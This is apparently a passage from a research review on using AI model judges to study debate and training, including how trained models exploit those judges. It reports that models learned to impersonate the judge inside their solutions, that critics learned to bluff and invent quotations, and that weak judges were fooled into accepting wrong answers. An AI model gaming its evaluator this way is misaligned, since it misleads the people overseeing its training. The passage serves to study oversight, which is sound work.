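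Assigning beliefs to the models brought their starting accuracy close to people's, but the models probably still had the facts and were only playing someone who lacked them. They were also instructed both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so an unchanged answer could mean either that the debate was unconvincing or that the model was still playing its role.

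Carro and colleagues found that using panels of model judges did not reliably improve accuracy, even when they increased the panels from three judges to seven. This was partly because every debate went to two panels, one in which most judges were assigned the correct belief and one in which most were assigned the mistaken one. If judges keep their assigned beliefs, majority votes will be right half the time, whatever the panel's size. The one exception was discussion among seven judges drawn from different models, which raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of backgrounds helped.

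### Training against a model judge

Model judges are most valuable for studying training. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic slowed the exploitation of a model judge and raised peak accuracy by 2 points, closing about 45% of the gap between ordinary training with the judge and training with the correct answers.

Without a critic, the model learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or another participant. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person would probably not mistake a line in a solution for their own verdict, so this trick's success is weak evidence about which tricks would work on people.

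Other findings are specific enough to test on human raters. Asking the judge to compare two solutions, the usual format in RLHF, led to faster exploitation than asking about one. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics learned to bluff and invent quotations. Letting the other side reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. All of these results come from mathematics problems with clear answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive errors may be much harder to catch on questions of value.

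Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether exploitation of a judge depends on how much more capable the judge is than the model being trained, or on the judge's own ability. Wang trained two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. The table shows three of the judges used with the smaller model.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
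|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less badly by the end (a correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings of model and judge). A larger advantage in ability over the model did not delay the fooling as expected. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's initial accuracy from that of its advantage over the model, and judges of about the same size from different families differed widely.

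Wang also trained both models with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model improved by 5.4 points, so the judges were probably the reason it failed to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller model showed no clear improvement even with the correct answers, so its lack of progress under the judges cannot be attributed to them, although its large losses under the weakest judges are still striking.

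The correlation suggests testing human raters before training begins to see how well they separate right from wrong outputs. It is unknown whether this test would predict how badly a trained model fools them. Even among model judges, Wang's attempt to predict the outcome for new judges was inconclusive.

A study like this is practical only with model judges. Its 42 runs against judges required at least 400,000 verdicts, which would have cost $100,000 if people had made them at a minute per verdict and $15 an hour. But a single run of 150 steps needs only 9,600 verdicts, or about $2,400 at the same rate, so researchers could use model judges to find the most informative comparison and repeat a small version of it with people.

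### Correcting a model with a sample of people

Hullman and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour. Researchers can use models alone to explore designs, but to establish a result they should combine the models' answers with some from people. Suppose a model judge accepts 30% of 10,000 wrong outputs. People judge a random 500 of the 10,000 and accept 42%, while the model accepts 31% of the same 500. The model's acceptance rate is 11 points lower than people's on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the share of all 10,000 outputs that people would accept is 30% + 11 points = 41%.

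The correction removes the model's average bias without assuming that the model thinks like a person. Measuring the effect of an assistant or a new question requires human answers in each condition, because the model's bias may differ between conditions. The method saves money only if the model predicts people's individual answers fairly well. Otherwise, the 9,500 model judgments add almost nothing to the 500 human judgments.
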